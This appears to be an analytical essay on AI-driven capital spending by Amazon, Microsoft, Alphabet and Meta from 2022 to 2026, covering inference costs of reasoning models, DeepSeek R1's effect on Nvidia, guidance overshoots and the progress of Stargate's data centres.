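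Unusually, Meta's shift towards AI helped to lower its capex. On 1 February 2023, Meta cut its 2023 capex forecast from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, explaining that it was moving to a cheaper data-centre design that could handle both AI and other work. It then spent even less than the new forecast. Meta had stopped building to the old design before it was ready to build much to the new one. A year later, it expected capex growth in 2024 to come from servers and from construction at sites with the new design.

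ChatGPT probably didn't cause Meta's data-centre redesign. Meta took a $4.2 billion charge for the last quarter of 2022 that covered layoffs, office closures and the data-centre overhaul, according to Reuters' *Meta stuns Street with lower costs, big buyback, upbeat sales*. Meta must therefore have made at least part of the decision no later than about a month after ChatGPT's release. Data Center Dynamics reported that the charge included write-downs of data-centre assets, which a company is unlikely to plan in a few weeks.

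Investors gave Meta little reason to spend more. Its shares rose nearly 20% in after-hours trading on the day it cut its capex forecast, CNN (2023) reported. Meta also reported better sales than analysts had expected and a $40 billion increase in share buybacks that day, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from lower capex. Mark Zuckerberg had named efficiency and generative AI as Meta's two themes for 2023.

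Construction time slowed every company. Platformonomics says building cloud capacity takes several years because of permits, grid connections and scarce parts, and argues that the spending of 2024 took years to prepare. These delays explain why AWS and Google couldn't double their capacity in 2023, but not why their budgets fell or stayed flat, since a company in a hurry to build would have spent more on land, buildings and power equipment while it waited for chips. The companies' own choices probably account for more of the lag in 2023 than construction delays do.

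### A change in composition before a change in size

If a company keeps its capital budget at $30 billion but raises its spending on AI accelerators from $3 billion to $9 billion, its AI investment triples while its total capex stays the same. Something like this seems to have happened across the industry in 2023.

No hyperscaler published its spending on accelerators, so the evidence comes from the sellers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in one quarter of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its *Data Insights* describes a 2023 surge in the computing power sold each quarter, followed by growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Sales of computing power therefore grew fastest in 2023, when the hyperscalers' capex fell.

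Computing power is an imperfect measure of hyperscalers' spending because newer chips do more per dollar and the hyperscalers weren't the only buyers. Nvidia's revenue is measured in dollars, but it also includes sales to other buyers. Together, the two measures are strong evidence that accelerators took a larger share of hyperscalers' capex in 2023, but they aren't enough to calculate that share.

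Microsoft's capex grew and its composition changed at the same time. When an analyst asked in July 2023 whether the increase was mostly for AI, Hood answered that it was "really quite broad", covering buildings, ordinary processors, AI chips and networking equipment. She added that Microsoft had been slow to add ordinary capacity over the previous year. Some of the rise that summer was therefore delayed spending on ordinary cloud capacity.

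Platformonomics estimates Microsoft's extra AI spending from the share of revenue that went to capex. That share had been steady at 13–14% for years, then rose by about four points in 2023. The rise equals about $9 billion, or 70% of that year's increase in capex. This estimate falls between the trend method's two figures for the excess, $6 billion on the 25% trend and $10 billion on the 10% trend. All three figures leave out any AI chips that Microsoft bought in place of ordinary servers within its usual budget.

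AWS's share of Amazon's capex rose from 41% in 2022 to 46% in 2023, even though AWS spent less, because the rest of the company cut its spending faster. In 2024 the share reached 64%, and AWS accounted for about $28 billion of the $30 billion increase in Amazon's capex. Platformonomics warns against treating all of this as AI spending, since AWS still had to buy equipment for an ordinary cloud business with more than $100 billion in revenue.

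### How large was the excess?

Epoch AI measured 70% annual growth in capex at the four hyperscalers and Oracle, more than twice the earlier rate of 31%. Its first estimate, based on data from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, was 72%, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Over those two and a half years, the five companies' capex roughly quadrupled, to $140.6 billion a quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the trend held for another quarter, with spending of $156.1 billion against a projection of $155.1 billion.

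If capex had grown 31% a year from the same starting point, it would have reached about $71 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The companies spent about $70 billion more than that, so the excess made up half of their capex that quarter.

However, that calculation starts near the low point of 2023, which makes the excess look larger. Extending the same 31% trend from 2022 instead gives about $358 billion for the four hyperscalers in 2025. They spent $416 billion, so the excess is only 14% of the total.

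The larger estimate is probably closer to the truth. Using a 31% trend means assuming that capex would have kept growing about three times as fast as revenue without an AI boom, which would have raised capex as a share of revenue by more than two-thirds in three years. Synergy's figures don't depend on that assumption. The companies it tracks spent less than 9% of revenue on capex in 2021 and nearly 18% in the second quarter of 2025, or $127 billion on revenue of $720 billion. At the 2021 share, they would have spent less than $65 billion that quarter, so the excess is again about half of their capex.

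### The money that went to laboratories

Investors could buy shares in an AI laboratory much faster than they could build a data centre. The table lists the main funding rounds that four of OpenAI's competitors announced after Mistral raised its first €105 million in June 2023.

| Date | Laboratory | Amount | How investors paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Inflection | $1.3 billion | Cash and cloud credit, from Microsoft, Nvidia and others |
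| September 2023 | Anthropic | Up to $4 billion | Amazon paid $1.25 billion at first and $2.75 billion in March 2024 |
| October 2023 | Anthropic | Up to $2 billion | Google promised $500 million at first and the rest over time |
| December 2023 | Mistral | €385 million | Mostly venture capital |
| May 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Mostly venture capital and other funds |
| June 2024 | Mistral | €600 million | €468 million in shares, €132 million in debt |
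| November 2024 | Anthropic | $4 billion | Amazon, in stages |
| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Funds and chipmakers |

Inflection's round came seven months after ChatGPT's release, and Amazon's first deal with Anthropic came three months after that. Amazon was willing to put billions into a language-model company in the same year that it cut AWS's capex, and its first payment to Anthropic equaled almost half of that cut. Capex alone therefore understates Amazon's interest in AI. Platformonomics suggests that Amazon invested because its own language model was behind and it needed Anthropic's for its own use.

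The laboratories received the money more slowly than the headline amounts suggest. Amazon and Google promised Anthropic up to $6 billion in the autumn of 2023, but their initial payments totalled $1.75 billion, or 29%. Cloud credit could pay for computing but not for salaries. Anthropic also agreed to make AWS its main cloud provider, so some of Amazon's investment would return as fees. When AWS buys machines to serve Anthropic, the purchase appears in Amazon's capex, so adding the investment to the capex would count some of the same money twice. xAI's data centre in Memphis avoids this double counting because xAI built it itself and the hyperscalers' totals exclude it.

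The rounds in the table total about $24 billion, only 6% of what the four hyperscalers spent on capex in 2023 and 2024. The money did not always produce a lasting competitor. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, less than nine months after the company's large round.

### Did GPT-4 have an effect of its own?

Epoch AI measures its trend from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In an email to CIO Dive, Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, dates the same boom to ChatGPT's launch. Neither choice is evidence of what caused the boom. The second quarter of 2023 was the first full quarter after GPT-4's release, but it was also about when orders placed soon after ChatGPT's release would have begun to arrive.

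GPT-4's public release is too late a starting point for measuring Microsoft's response. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, and Microsoft began using it in its new Bing in February 2023. Microsoft's managers may have been planning for GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out.

When Microsoft announced its spending increase in April 2023, six weeks after GPT-4's release, Satya Nadella mentioned ChatGPT and GPT-4 together as models the company offered to customers. The number of organisations using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud had risen tenfold in the first quarter, to more than 2,500. GPT-4 came out only 17 days before that quarter ended, so most of the rise was probably due to ChatGPT and to Microsoft opening the service to all its cloud customers in January. By July the number was above 11,000. GPT-4, which was available throughout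 that second period, may have helped, but customers could also have been responding to ChatGPT after months of internal approvals.

The other companies had no early access to GPT-4, so their budgets are a better test of how quickly its release affected spending. The release does not appear to have persuaded Meta or Alphabet to spend more at once, since Meta finished 2023 below the capex range it had set in February and Alphabet's capex was essentially flat. What the companies told investors changed only with the results published that summer. Shih (2023), in *Earnings, hyperscale, CapEx, AI, colocation wins, footprint expansions, appointments*, noted in August that the hyperscalers were now saying AI would push up their capex. By then they had seen GPT-4, eight months of ChatGPT's growth and Nvidia's forecast.

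Some laboratory funding also came too early to have been a response to GPT-4's release. Google had put about $300 million into Anthropic by early February 2023, according to press reports at the time. The larger rounds all came after the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

GPT-4 could still have given companies a different reason to spend than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT showed that many people wanted to use a language model, which was a reason to buy machines for inference. The case for buying training machines came from GPT-4, which showed that a larger and more expensive model was much better than its predecessor. If budgets listed training and inference separately, a rise in training capacity from the spring of 2023 would suggest that GPT-4 had an effect. But the same accelerators can do both jobs, and Hood told investors that Microsoft gained from sharing them across its products. Separating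 the two effects would be possible only with the companies' internal records of who asked for the chips and when.

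## How did reasoning models and DeepSeek R1 change spending?

GPT-4 had strengthened the case for buying machines to train larger models. Reasoning models gave companies a reason to spend more on answering each customer's question, because such a model is more likely to be right if it can write more steps before its final answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference-time scaling and reports particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Companies still had reason to pay for larger training runs, which also kept improving models.

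The last few points of accuracy can be very expensive. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on abstract visual puzzles, found that the model solved 75.7% of the puzzles at a lower level of effort and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. A customer who needs the higher score has to pay for the extra computation on every puzzle.

### What a longer answer costs

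Developers charge by the token, a word or part of a word. Suppose a customer sends a question of 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main conventional model at the time, answers in 500 tokens, while a reasoning model writes 10,000, most of them intermediate steps. The token counts are assumptions, and the prices are the developers' list prices in January 2025.

| Model | Tokens written | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of one answer |
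|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 500 | $2.50 / $10 | 0.75 cents |
| Hypothetical reasoning model at GPT-4o's prices | 10,000 | $2.50 / $10 | 10.25 cents |
| o1 | 10,000 | $15 / $60 | 61.5 cents |
| R1 | 10,000 | $0.55 / $2.19 | 2.2 cents |

The extra tokens a reasoning model generates are enough to make an answer about 14 times as expensive as a short answer from GPT-4o. With o1's higher prices included, the answer is 82 times as expensive. An answer from R1 costs a twenty-seventh as much as one from o1, but still three times as much as the short GPT-4o answer.

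A developer pays for a training run once but for inference with every answer. If a model cost $100 million to train and answers 100 million questions a day, short answers at GPT-4o's prices take 133 days to cost as much as the training. Reasoning answers at the same prices take ten days. (This treats the developer's price as its cost, which ignores any profit or loss on each answer.)

Long chains of steps also slow the chips down. To write each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and stored data about all the text so far from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that chips able to write 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input could write only 500 million a second for requests with 128,000. Processing the longer input accounts for part of the drop. Writing tokens depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed,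 so the shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a particular problem for reasoning models.

Reasoning models also need a lot of inference during training. In a method called reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many problems and reward it for right answers. Each attempt is a long answer that costs money to generate. Some of the work that companies record as training is therefore the same kind of computing they do to serve customers.

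### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December. Within a week of the o3 announcement, DeepSeek published V3, a conventional language model. It built R1 on V3 and released it on 20 January 2025.

The famous training cost of $5.576 million is for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that training at $294,000 in a paper in *Nature*.

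The omitted experiments probably cost several times as much as the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of companies' final training runs with their total spending on computation for research and development (R&D). The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the computation behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the shares cover all the models a company released over about a year, and DeepSeek may have worked differently.

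It is fairer to compare DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the roughly $500 million that Denain and Wu attribute to OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, which produced several models, than with OpenAI's $5 billion in spending on R&D computing. Many commentators instead compared DeepSeek's figure with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

DeepSeek may also have saved money by following others. A company behind the leaders can learn which ideas work without paying for all the failures, so it should devote a larger share of its computation to final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. If followers have this advantage, R1's low cost doesn't show that OpenAI could have developed o1 as cheaply.

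### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost more market value than any company had ever lost in one day. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier, and its free chatbot had just reached the top of Apple's US app chart. As with ChatGPT, investors seem to have reacted to a popular product rather than to a technical paper, although press coverage had also been building for days.

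Investors who sold feared that if DeepSeek could match o1 with much less computation, the industry would need far fewer chips. Optimists expected cheaper AI to attract so much extra use that demand for chips would rise. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had made this case online the night before, citing the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

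The disagreement is about the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a new method cuts the chips needed per answer to a fraction *h* of the previous number, and the price falls in proportion. With an elasticity of *e*, use is multiplied by *h*<sup>−*e*</sup>, so the total number of chips needed is multiplied by *h*<sup>1−*e*</sup>. The table shows the results when *h* is one tenth.

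| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Down 68% |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

If developers pass on the whole saving, the bearish argument holds when the elasticity is below 1, and the optimistic reply holds when it is above 1. If they need a tenth as many chips for the same work but cut prices only to about a third of their previous level, the elasticity has to exceed 2 before demand for chips rises.

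Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected to the panic on different grounds, arguing that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. If so, a company that had budgeted for that trend had no reason to change its plans. This argument doesn't depend on any particular elasticity, though Amodei wasn't a neutral judge, because Anthropic was buying large amounts of computing power.

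### What the hyperscalers told investors

Microsoft and Meta gave spending guidance both before and after the fall.

| Date in 2025 | Company | Guidance | Before or after 27 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft | About $80 billion on AI data centres in the fiscal year ending in June | Before |
| 24 January | Meta | $60–65 billion in 2025 | Before |
| 29 January | Microsoft | Two more quarters at about the $22.6 billion it had just spent | After |
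| 29 January | Meta | $60–65 billion, unchanged | After |
| 4 February | Alphabet | About $75 billion in 2025 | After |
| 6 February | Amazon | About $105 billion, if every quarter matched the last one's $26.3 billion | After |

Neither Microsoft nor Meta cut its plans. Meta gave its first figure four days after R1's release, so its managers may already have taken the model into account. Alphabet and Amazon had said in October 2024 only that they expected to spend more in 2025, so their later figures can't be compared with earlier ones. Alphabet's $75 billion was still well above what analysts expected.

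This guidance is good evidence that R1 didn't deter the largest buyers. It is poor evidence about elasticity because the companies had already committed much of the money to buildings and chips, and two weeks was too short to measure how customers responded to cheaper models. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January that it was too early to judge what DeepSeek meant for capital spending.

The guidance was no sign of a new surge either. Taking the middle of Meta's range and four quarters at Microsoft's latest rate, the four companies' plans add up to about $333 billion. That is 33% more than they spent in 2024, close to their average growth before ChatGPT and about half of their growth in 2024. (They ended up spending $416 billion, having raised their plans during the year.)

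Chip rental prices are a better test of the bearish argument, which implies that chips should become easier to get as models become more efficient. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The optimists were therefore right that demand for chips would grow, though not necessarily because models became cheaper to use. Models also became more useful, and customers would probably have bought more of a better product even at the old price.

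### Did computing power move from training to inference?

Inference made up a larger share of OpenAI's computing costs in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computation for R&D and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The estimate comes from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. It excludes the computing power Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

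The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft included $10.6 billion for R&D and $6.0 billion for cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running models for customers. Inference therefore rose from about 26% of the total to 36%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split closer to even. The two figures can differ because OpenAI also rented machines from other companies, and because accountants may not divide costs the way engineers divide chips.

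Anthropic's share moved in the opposite direction. The company published its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates how Anthropic divided its computing costs.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
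| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share spent on serving customers, at most | 44% | 27% |

R&D still took most of Anthropic's computing budget almost two years after o1. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider market, where training is seen as the main use of AI data centres today and inference is expected to overtake it by the end of the decade.

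Anthropic's falling share doesn't mean that it did less inference, because its accounts count some inference as R&D. This includes the inference used in reinforcement learning and when employees use Claude to write code and run experiments. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had available, so the 27% partly reflects how it divided a limited supply. The share would probably have been higher if it had given customers more machines.

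Anthropic's total computing costs tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and came to about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter, mainly because it had secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term deals at much higher prices than its long-term contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Its willingness to pay those prices suggests that it had no spare capacity.

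### Is demand for tokens outgrowing supply?

The number of tokens that AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI cites Google's claim that it was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second, and an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of about 5 billion worldwide. Both totals probably combine tokens that models read with tokens they write, and the written ones cost much more.

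To estimate supply, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how long they would take to do the calculations and move the data, then adjusted the results to match 111 real tests on Nvidia chips. It found that the chips could generate 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones and 500 million for long ones. This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips.

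Those chips could have handled all the world's tokens if every request had been short or medium in length. But if demand is a fifth of capacity and keeps growing tenfold a year, it will overtake supply in about 18 months. Capacity would run short much sooner if requests were long, as they typically are for AI agents that work through tasks in many steps.

The growth rates are more informative than the date of any crunch. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing today's tokens are, and a company can serve many more tokens by switching customers to a smaller model. Tokens also measure value poorly. If a new model reasons for twice as long to give the same answer, token volume doubles and customers gain nothing.

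According to S&P Global, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all reported in early 2026 that demand exceeded supply, and they planned to spend a combined $495 billion that year, 61% more than in 2025. Executives who are asking investors to accept such budgets have an interest in describing demand as strong. The rise in chip rental prices makes their claims more credible because it reflects what customers paid.

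### How much of the spending was due to reasoning models?

Reasoning models probably helped keep investment growing, but there is no sign that they made it grow faster. Epoch AI found that capex had been growing 70% a year since well before o1 and was still growing at that rate in early 2026.

That may be too strict a test, since spending rarely grows by 70% a year for long without new reasons to spend. The companies' initial plans for 2025 implied much slower growth, but they spent about $83 billion more than planned. They may have spent more because of reasoning models, but several other things also changed that year.

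Growth in ChatGPT's users could explain most of the rise in OpenAI's inference costs. The company's cost of revenue grew 2.8-fold, from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. Sam Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, a 2.7-fold increase. The cost per user therefore changed little, although OpenAI may have served each user many more tokens for the same money as chips and models became more efficient. Most of them used the free service. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that by mid-2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million paying subscribers.

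Coding agents became the main source of new demand in 2026. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes that year's shortage of computing power to sudden success in "really just one use case, software development". Businesses using Claude for software and office work account for much of Anthropic's growth, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would come to $66,000 over 220 working days.

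Coding agents and reasoning models overlap as explanations for the rush of 2026, because agents need to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes over many steps, and reasoning training improved those skills. But o1 had been available for more than a year before the rush, so reasoning alone wasn't enough to cause it. Developers also had to build tools that let models edit files and run tests, and companies had to trust the models with their code.

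Much of the world's AI hardware was doing other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. About half of Google's computing power went to its cloud business, and part of the rest ran systems such as video recommendation. Meta used many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

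Rivalry also pushed up spending. In 2025 Meta offered leading researchers very large pay packages and promised its new AI laboratory as much computing power as any competitor had. Late that year it began renting capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, on top of the data centres it was building. Meta was trying to catch up with companies whose best products were reasoning models, so this spending may have been partly an indirect response to those models.

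## Did companies spend what they announced?

The hyperscalers spent $416 billion in 2025, 66% more than in 2024 and a quarter more than their initial plans implied. The table compares those plans with Platformonomics' count of actual spending.

| 2025 | Opening figure ($ billion) | Spent ($ billion) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 105 | 134.7 | 28% |
| Microsoft | 90 | 118 | 31% |
| Alphabet | 75 | 91.5 | 22% |
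| Meta | 60–65 | 72.2 | 16% |
| Four companies | 333 | 416 | 25% |

Amazon and Microsoft account for more than two-thirds of the overshoot, but their opening figures were the latest quarter's rate extended over the year. Alphabet and Meta gave guidance for the full year and together exceeded it by 19%, which is a fairer measure of how low guidance was. A small part of Amazon's overshoot arises because its guidance covers cash capex, while Platformonomics also counts finance leases.

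### Guidance for 2026

The companies' forecasts for 2026 started much higher and kept rising until the summer. The guidance below comes from Platformonomics. Microsoft's spending to September comes from UDN's *微軟財報／Azure雲端強勁成長48% 自由現金流高於預估…盤後股價漲* (2026), and Amazon's is the total minus the other companies' spending.

| 2026 ($ billion) | January guidance | July guidance | October guidance | Spent by end of September |
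|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 179 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 132 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 86 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (outside estimate) | 175 | 170 | 118 |
| Four companies | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 | 515 |

Microsoft lowered its capex forecast from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July because of an accounting change, without cutting investment, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had extended the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years. Under American accounting rules, a lease usually counts as a finance lease if it runs for most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of one expected to last 25. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, which are not included in capex, as its finance chief, Amy Hood, explained in remarks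 quoted by CFO Dive.

Under the old accounting, Microsoft's October forecast would be about $185 billion and the four companies' total would be $735–755 billion. The midpoint of the total has risen by about $100 billion since January. Microsoft accounts for $45 billion of the increase, but its January figure was Platformonomics' estimate, because Microsoft gives no calendar-year guidance in January. The other three companies raised their own forecasts by a combined $55 billion, or 11%.

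Even the October guidance may be too low. To stay within $220 billion, Amazon could spend only about $41 billion in the last quarter, after spending $78.7 billion in the quarter before. If it spent $78.7 billion again, its total for the year would be about $258 billion, including finance leases.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Alphabet raised its capex forecast mainly because of demand, by $5 billion in April 2026 and by another $15 billion in July. In April, it had $462 billion of signed cloud business that it had not yet delivered, nearly twice as much as a quarter earlier, according to *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026). Microsoft also expected to be short of capacity for the rest of the year.

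Rivalry probably contributed, although it is harder to document. Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta to have "industry-leading levels of compute", and a company with that aim has to spend more whenever its competitors do. But Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced their April forecasts on the same day, so none could have been responding to the others' new forecasts.

Companies also had a reason to start with cautious forecasts. In April, Meta's shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading when it raised its spending forecast by up to $10 billion. A high forecast in January could cause a similar fall before the company had any new revenue to justify the spending. Caution would help explain why all four companies spent more in 2025 than they first forecast, but so would an unexpected rise in demand that affected all of them.

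### How much of the increase was price?

Of the four companies, only Microsoft published an estimate of how much of its spending came from higher component prices. It attributed about $25 billion, or 13%, of its $190 billion forecast to them. Meta gave the same reason for its increase but no figure.

| | Microsoft alone | Same share at all four companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 forecast, old accounting | $190 billion | $745 billion |
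| Increase over 2025 | $72 billion | $329 billion |
| Part due to higher prices | $25 billion | $98 billion |
| Price as a share of the increase | 35% | 30% |

If the other three companies faced the same price increases as Microsoft, the four companies' combined purchases would grow 56% in volume in 2026, while their spending would grow 79%. If the price increases affected only Microsoft, they would account for 8% of the four companies' spending increase, which is the minimum. The true share is probably closer to 30%, since all four buy memory from the same few manufacturers, but it may be somewhat lower because part of Amazon's capex pays for warehouses and vehicles.

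Prices may explain much more of the change in guidance during the year. The $98 billion is almost as large as the $100 billion increase in guidance since January. If none of the companies had expected higher prices in January, they could have raised their forecasts by $98 billion without ordering more servers. But they had probably allowed for some of the price increase, and Alphabet's growing backlog shows that it also had more customers to serve.

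### Microsoft's two slowdowns

Microsoft gave up gigawatts of leased capacity during a brief slowdown in late 2024, which Platformonomics calls "The Big Pause". Microsoft's reasons remain unclear, but it may have wanted to avoid building for OpenAI, which was about to buy elsewhere.

The pause hardly shows in Microsoft's annual spending. Its capex grew 56% in 2025, more slowly than the other three companies' capex but still far above the opening figure. The pause may have affected capacity later. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so sites that Microsoft gave up in late 2024 might have opened in the second half of 2026, when it had too little capacity for its customers.

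Microsoft spent $45.2 billion between July and September 2026, about $5 billion less than it had planned, and cut its forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. By then it was renting some of its AI chips from smaller cloud companies. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports Hood's explanation that these suppliers would deliver some capacity late, in the first half of 2027.

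Satellite images support her account. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* reports two likely causes identified by the research firm Aterio. A data centre that the cloud company IREN was building for Microsoft in Texas still had no backup generators or cooling equipment on 21 October. At a New Jersey site that Microsoft planned to use through another supplier, Nebius, about 140 megawatts might be delayed into 2027 after trouble with generator permits. Microsoft didn't name the late suppliers, so the link to these sites is Aterio's inference.

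Weak demand is an unlikely explanation for the cut. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew 48%, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft also spent a larger share of its capex on short-lived equipment such as chips, about 75%, up from about 66% in the previous three quarters, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. A company that expected weak demand would more likely have cut chip orders first, since chips lose their value fastest.

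Other builders faced the same limit. ServerNews cites estimates that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 could slip to 2027 or later, mainly because of a lack of electricity. A company can therefore spend less than its guidance even while it is trying to spend more.

### Did the training pauses change any budgets?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some AI training in the summer of 2026 over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, announced on 18 August, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

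These pauses did not change any of the four hyperscalers' published budgets. Between July and October, Amazon and Alphabet kept their guidance, Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft cut its guidance because of late deliveries. Anthropic was still paying high prices for extra short-term capacity in the third quarter.

The pauses were a weak test of the budgets because they were short or recent, and the laboratories could use idle training chips to serve customers. The hyperscalers had also ordered most of their equipment for the year by August. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the lease the day before OpenAI announced its first pause, but OpenAI must have negotiated it earlier. A long pause, or one that several laboratories expected to continue, would be more likely to affect the budgets for 2027. Platformonomics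 expects the four companies to spend a trillion dollars that year "barring some serious 'pacing'" of the AI market.

### What happened to Stargate's $500 billion?

Stargate is the best-known AI spending announcement of the period. At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI and its partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. The first equity funders were to be OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The pledge covered 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*.

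Spending did not follow immediately. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in March that he had not yet signed any contracts. More than half a year after the announcement, the partners apparently still had no contracts for new buildings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. They planned to finish only one small data centre by the end of 2025.

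OpenAI and Oracle then agreed in July 2025 to develop another 4.5 gigawatts. By April 2026, Stargate had seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The last column gives the latest stage that Epoch AI or the data-centre tracker Cleanview has reported for each site.

| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Owner of the hardware | Latest reported stage |
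|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | At least six of eight buildings delivered |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | Under construction, November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | Under construction, September 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Foundations, April 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Foundations, April 2026 |
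| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | First building's frame and roof, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 | SoftBank | Some land cleared, April 2026 |

Abilene was the only site known to be running by November 2026. Stargate's announcement can't have caused its construction, because workers began clearing the land in May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event. On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, which had 618 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took. That would bring the total to 824 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling and other needs, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

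Almost halfway through its four-year schedule, Stargate had delivered about 12% of its promised capacity and 6% of its promised spending. The percentages differ because the plan allowed $50 billion per gigawatt ($500 billion for 10 gigawatts), while Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene and Shackelford come to about $26 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, all 10 gigawatts would cost roughly $260 billion. The $500 billion may have included other expenses or replacement chips, or Epoch AI may have underestimated the cost of Stargate's on-site power plants.

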